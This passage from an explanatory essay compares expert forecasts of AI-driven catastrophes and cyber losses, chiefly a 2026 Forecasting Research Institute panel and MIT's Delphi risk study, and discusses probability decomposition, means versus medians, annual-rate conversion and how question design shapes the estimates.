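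The first two figures are easier to discuss than the 0.3%, because experts can compare them with the 2017 leak and what followed it. Questions with probabilities near 20% are also easier to score. When the true probability is 20%, it takes about 76 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster who says 20% from one who says 2%, compared with about 2,000 to detect the same tenfold error when the true probability is 1%. But the last step, from a worm to an enormous worm, is still just as hard to check.

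Long chains can also make a risk look smaller than it is. Suppose the organiser splits the 30% step into three, and the expert, unsure about them, gives each one 50%. The three probabilities multiply to 12.5%, so the overall chance falls from 0.3% to 0.125% without any new evidence. As with any decomposed estimate, it helps to ask for the overall probability as well.

### Reporting the spread

A median can hide the answers that matter most for rare attacks. If nine experts give an attack a 0.1% chance and one gives it 10%, the median is 0.1%, but that one expert's answer raises the mean to 1.09%. If the attack would cause $100 billion in damage, the expected damage is $100 million using the median and about $1.1 billion using the mean.

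The organiser should therefore publish every answer without names, or at least the median and the upper and lower quartiles. The reasons behind the highest and lowest answers are just as useful.

A confidence interval around the panel's average shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. It is not a substitute for showing how much the experts disagree, because with enough experts the interval can be narrow even if half of them say 1% and the other half say 40%.

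### Two panels compared

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among members of the public.

The other is MIT's Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 types of AI risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. On average, they gave catastrophic harm a probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. For "weapons and cyberattacks", the average was 21% (95% interval 15.1% to 27.5%).

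The periods differ, so the figures need converting before anyone compares them. If the risk is constant, a probability *P* over *T* years corresponds to this chance in each year:

yearly chance = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

| Panel and outcome | Stated chance | Period | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 panel, experts: 50 deaths or $100 billion | 62% | 24.5 years | 3.9% |
| June 2026 panel, superforecasters: same event | 70% | 24.5 years | 4.8% |
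| June 2026 panel, public: same event | 35% | 24.5 years | 1.7% |
| MIT study: catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 5 years | 4.6% |
| MIT study: same, with pragmatic precautions | 12% | 5 years | 2.5% |
| MIT study: each of 18 risks | At least 10% | 5 years | At least 2.1% |

The assumption of constant risk seems reasonable for the June panel. Its experts gave a 25% chance that a major event, if one occurs, would happen by 2031, and a 50% chance by 2035. Combined with the 62%, these answers imply an annual risk of about 3% until 2031, 5% from 2031 to 2035 and 4% after that.

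After conversion, the MIT study's 21% gives a higher yearly chance than the June panel's 62%. This is odd, because the MIT study's threshold is a million deaths, 20,000 times the June panel's, and its 21% covers only one type of risk.

In the MIT study, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years can't be lower than the largest chance given for a single risk, which is 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities". The June panel's answers imply only about a 16% chance of its much smaller event by 2031. The contrast would look greater still if the MIT study's 18 risks were treated as independent. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because the risks are probably correlated and they didn't ask about the combined probability.

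### How definitions may explain the gap

Forecasters in the two studies may disagree less than it appears from these numbers. Both studies use a financial threshold of $100 billion, but the June panel treats this as equivalent to 50 deaths and the MIT study treats it as equivalent to a million. The MIT study also counts intangible harms, so someone who thinks AI has a good chance of destroying democratic norms could give a high probability of catastrophe while expecting few deaths.

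Respondents to the MIT study may also have added up losses over the five years instead of imagining a single disaster. The June panel's forecasts of cybercrime losses show how much difference that would make. Assuming slow AI progress, the median expert expected losses reported to the FBI of $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031. Filling in the years between gives a total of about $170 billion for 2026 to 2030. Ordinary crime could therefore pass $100 billion without any catastrophe in the usual sense. (Much of that crime would be fraud, which the MIT study treats as a separate risk, and some would not involve AI.)

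If AI progresses rapidly, the panel's median forecasts are $31 billion, $50 billion and $70 billion for the same three years, with a one-in-four chance that losses reach $93 billion or more in 2031. So even then, the median expert thinks it unlikely that reported losses will reach $100 billion in a single year. These figures cover only losses reported to the FBI, and a worm could do much of its damage outside the US or go unreported. Still, the forecasts suggest that the 62% mainly reflects the possibility of 50 deaths. Respondents most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. An AI error that killed 50 hospital patients would count, even without an attacker.

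The MIT study's 21% isn't a forecast of cyberattacks either, because the category also includes chemical, biological, nuclear and autonomous weapons, and the figure doesn't show how much of the risk comes from cyberattacks. The study's financial scale also has a gap, because Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for "catastrophic" losses from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test but left the upper limit for "severe" losses at $10 billion. A worm that caused $50 billion in losses would fit neither level, and some experts may have counted it as catastrophic.

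Even a large difference between probabilities can come from a difference in thresholds. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasters in earlier tournaments gave AI catastrophe a 0.01% to 0.35% chance by 2030, but the tournaments defined catastrophe as about 800 million deaths. If an event 800 times as large is 800 times as rare, a 21% chance of a million deaths corresponds to about a 0.03% chance of 800 million, which is within the tournaments' range. This scaling rule is only an illustration, and the MIT category covers just some of the risks from AI, but the calculation shows that the estimates could be consistent.

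### How format and recruitment may explain it

An expert who has no idea how severe the harm will be, and divides 100 points evenly among five levels, puts 20 on catastrophe, close to the 21% average for weapons and cyberattacks. The averages for other risks were lower, so not all experts were dividing their points evenly, but the format may have moved answers towards 20%. It could also help explain why experts gave all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with pragmatic precautions. An organiser could test this by randomly giving half the experts a scale with three levels below catastrophic and the other half a scale with six. If the catastrophe figure were lower with more levels, the format would be partly responsible.

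The MIT study reports means, which a few very high answers can raise a lot, while the June panel reports medians. Saeri and colleagues say that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and the choice between means and medians matters most when there is such disagreement. They have published their data, so anyone can check how far the medians are from the means.

Recruitment may matter too. Experts in the MIT study could nominate themselves and rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially worried about the risks they study. The June panel's experts, by contrast, all answered about the same broad event.

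The June panel forecast losses under slow and rapid AI progress, and the wording of those scenarios is also a problem. Bouchard objects that even the slow scenario in the panel's first survey described considerable progress. Murphy replied that respondents choose the scenario that fits best, so "slow" also covers worlds with less progress than it describes. That is a fair defence of a question about which scenario will come closest, but the forecasts still don't show how much AI adds to cybercrime. The difference between $46 billion and $70 billion is between two amounts of AI progress, rather than between progress and none.

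### Do such numbers mislead?

The case against publishing these probabilities is that they look far more precise than they are. Halstead and Righetti accept that a single number can mislead when uncertainty is deep and experts disagree, and that people tend to give numbers too much weight. The effects of question format and of the worm survey's trillion-dollar bin support this concern.

They reply that decisions still need some basis, and that intuition without numbers is biased too. "A serious possibility" can mean 5% to one official and 40% to another, and they may not notice that they disagree. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, has similarly argued that policy debates in such a complicated field are harder without probabilities to refer to. Halstead and Righetti also think that a rough order of magnitude can be enough to guide a decision, as long as it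 comes with a wide interval and a description of the evidence.

The reply succeeds when the decision doesn't depend on the exact figure. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million a year and would prevent a quarter of worms that do $100 billion of damage. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of such a worm is above:

$50 million / (0.25 × $100 billion) = 0.2%

If nearly all of a panel's answers are between 0.5% and 5%, the precaution is worthwhile on these assumptions, even though the experts differ by a factor of ten. If the answers run from 0.01% to 1%, the panel hasn't settled whether the precaution is worthwhile, and quoting its median would hide that. The official then needs better evidence about the chance of an attack, a cheaper precaution, or a reason for acting that doesn't depend on the expected loss, such as an unwillingness to risk a loss the country couldn't absorb.

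The objection is much stronger against a single figure for expected damage, because one expert's guess about a trillion-dollar attack can determine that figure. Separate probabilities for losses above $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion are more useful, partly because institutions care about different levels. California's law on advanced AI uses a threshold of $1 billion in economic harm, while OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion in harm. Forecasters can estimate how likely each of those losses is, but governments and companies still have to decide how much risk to accept.
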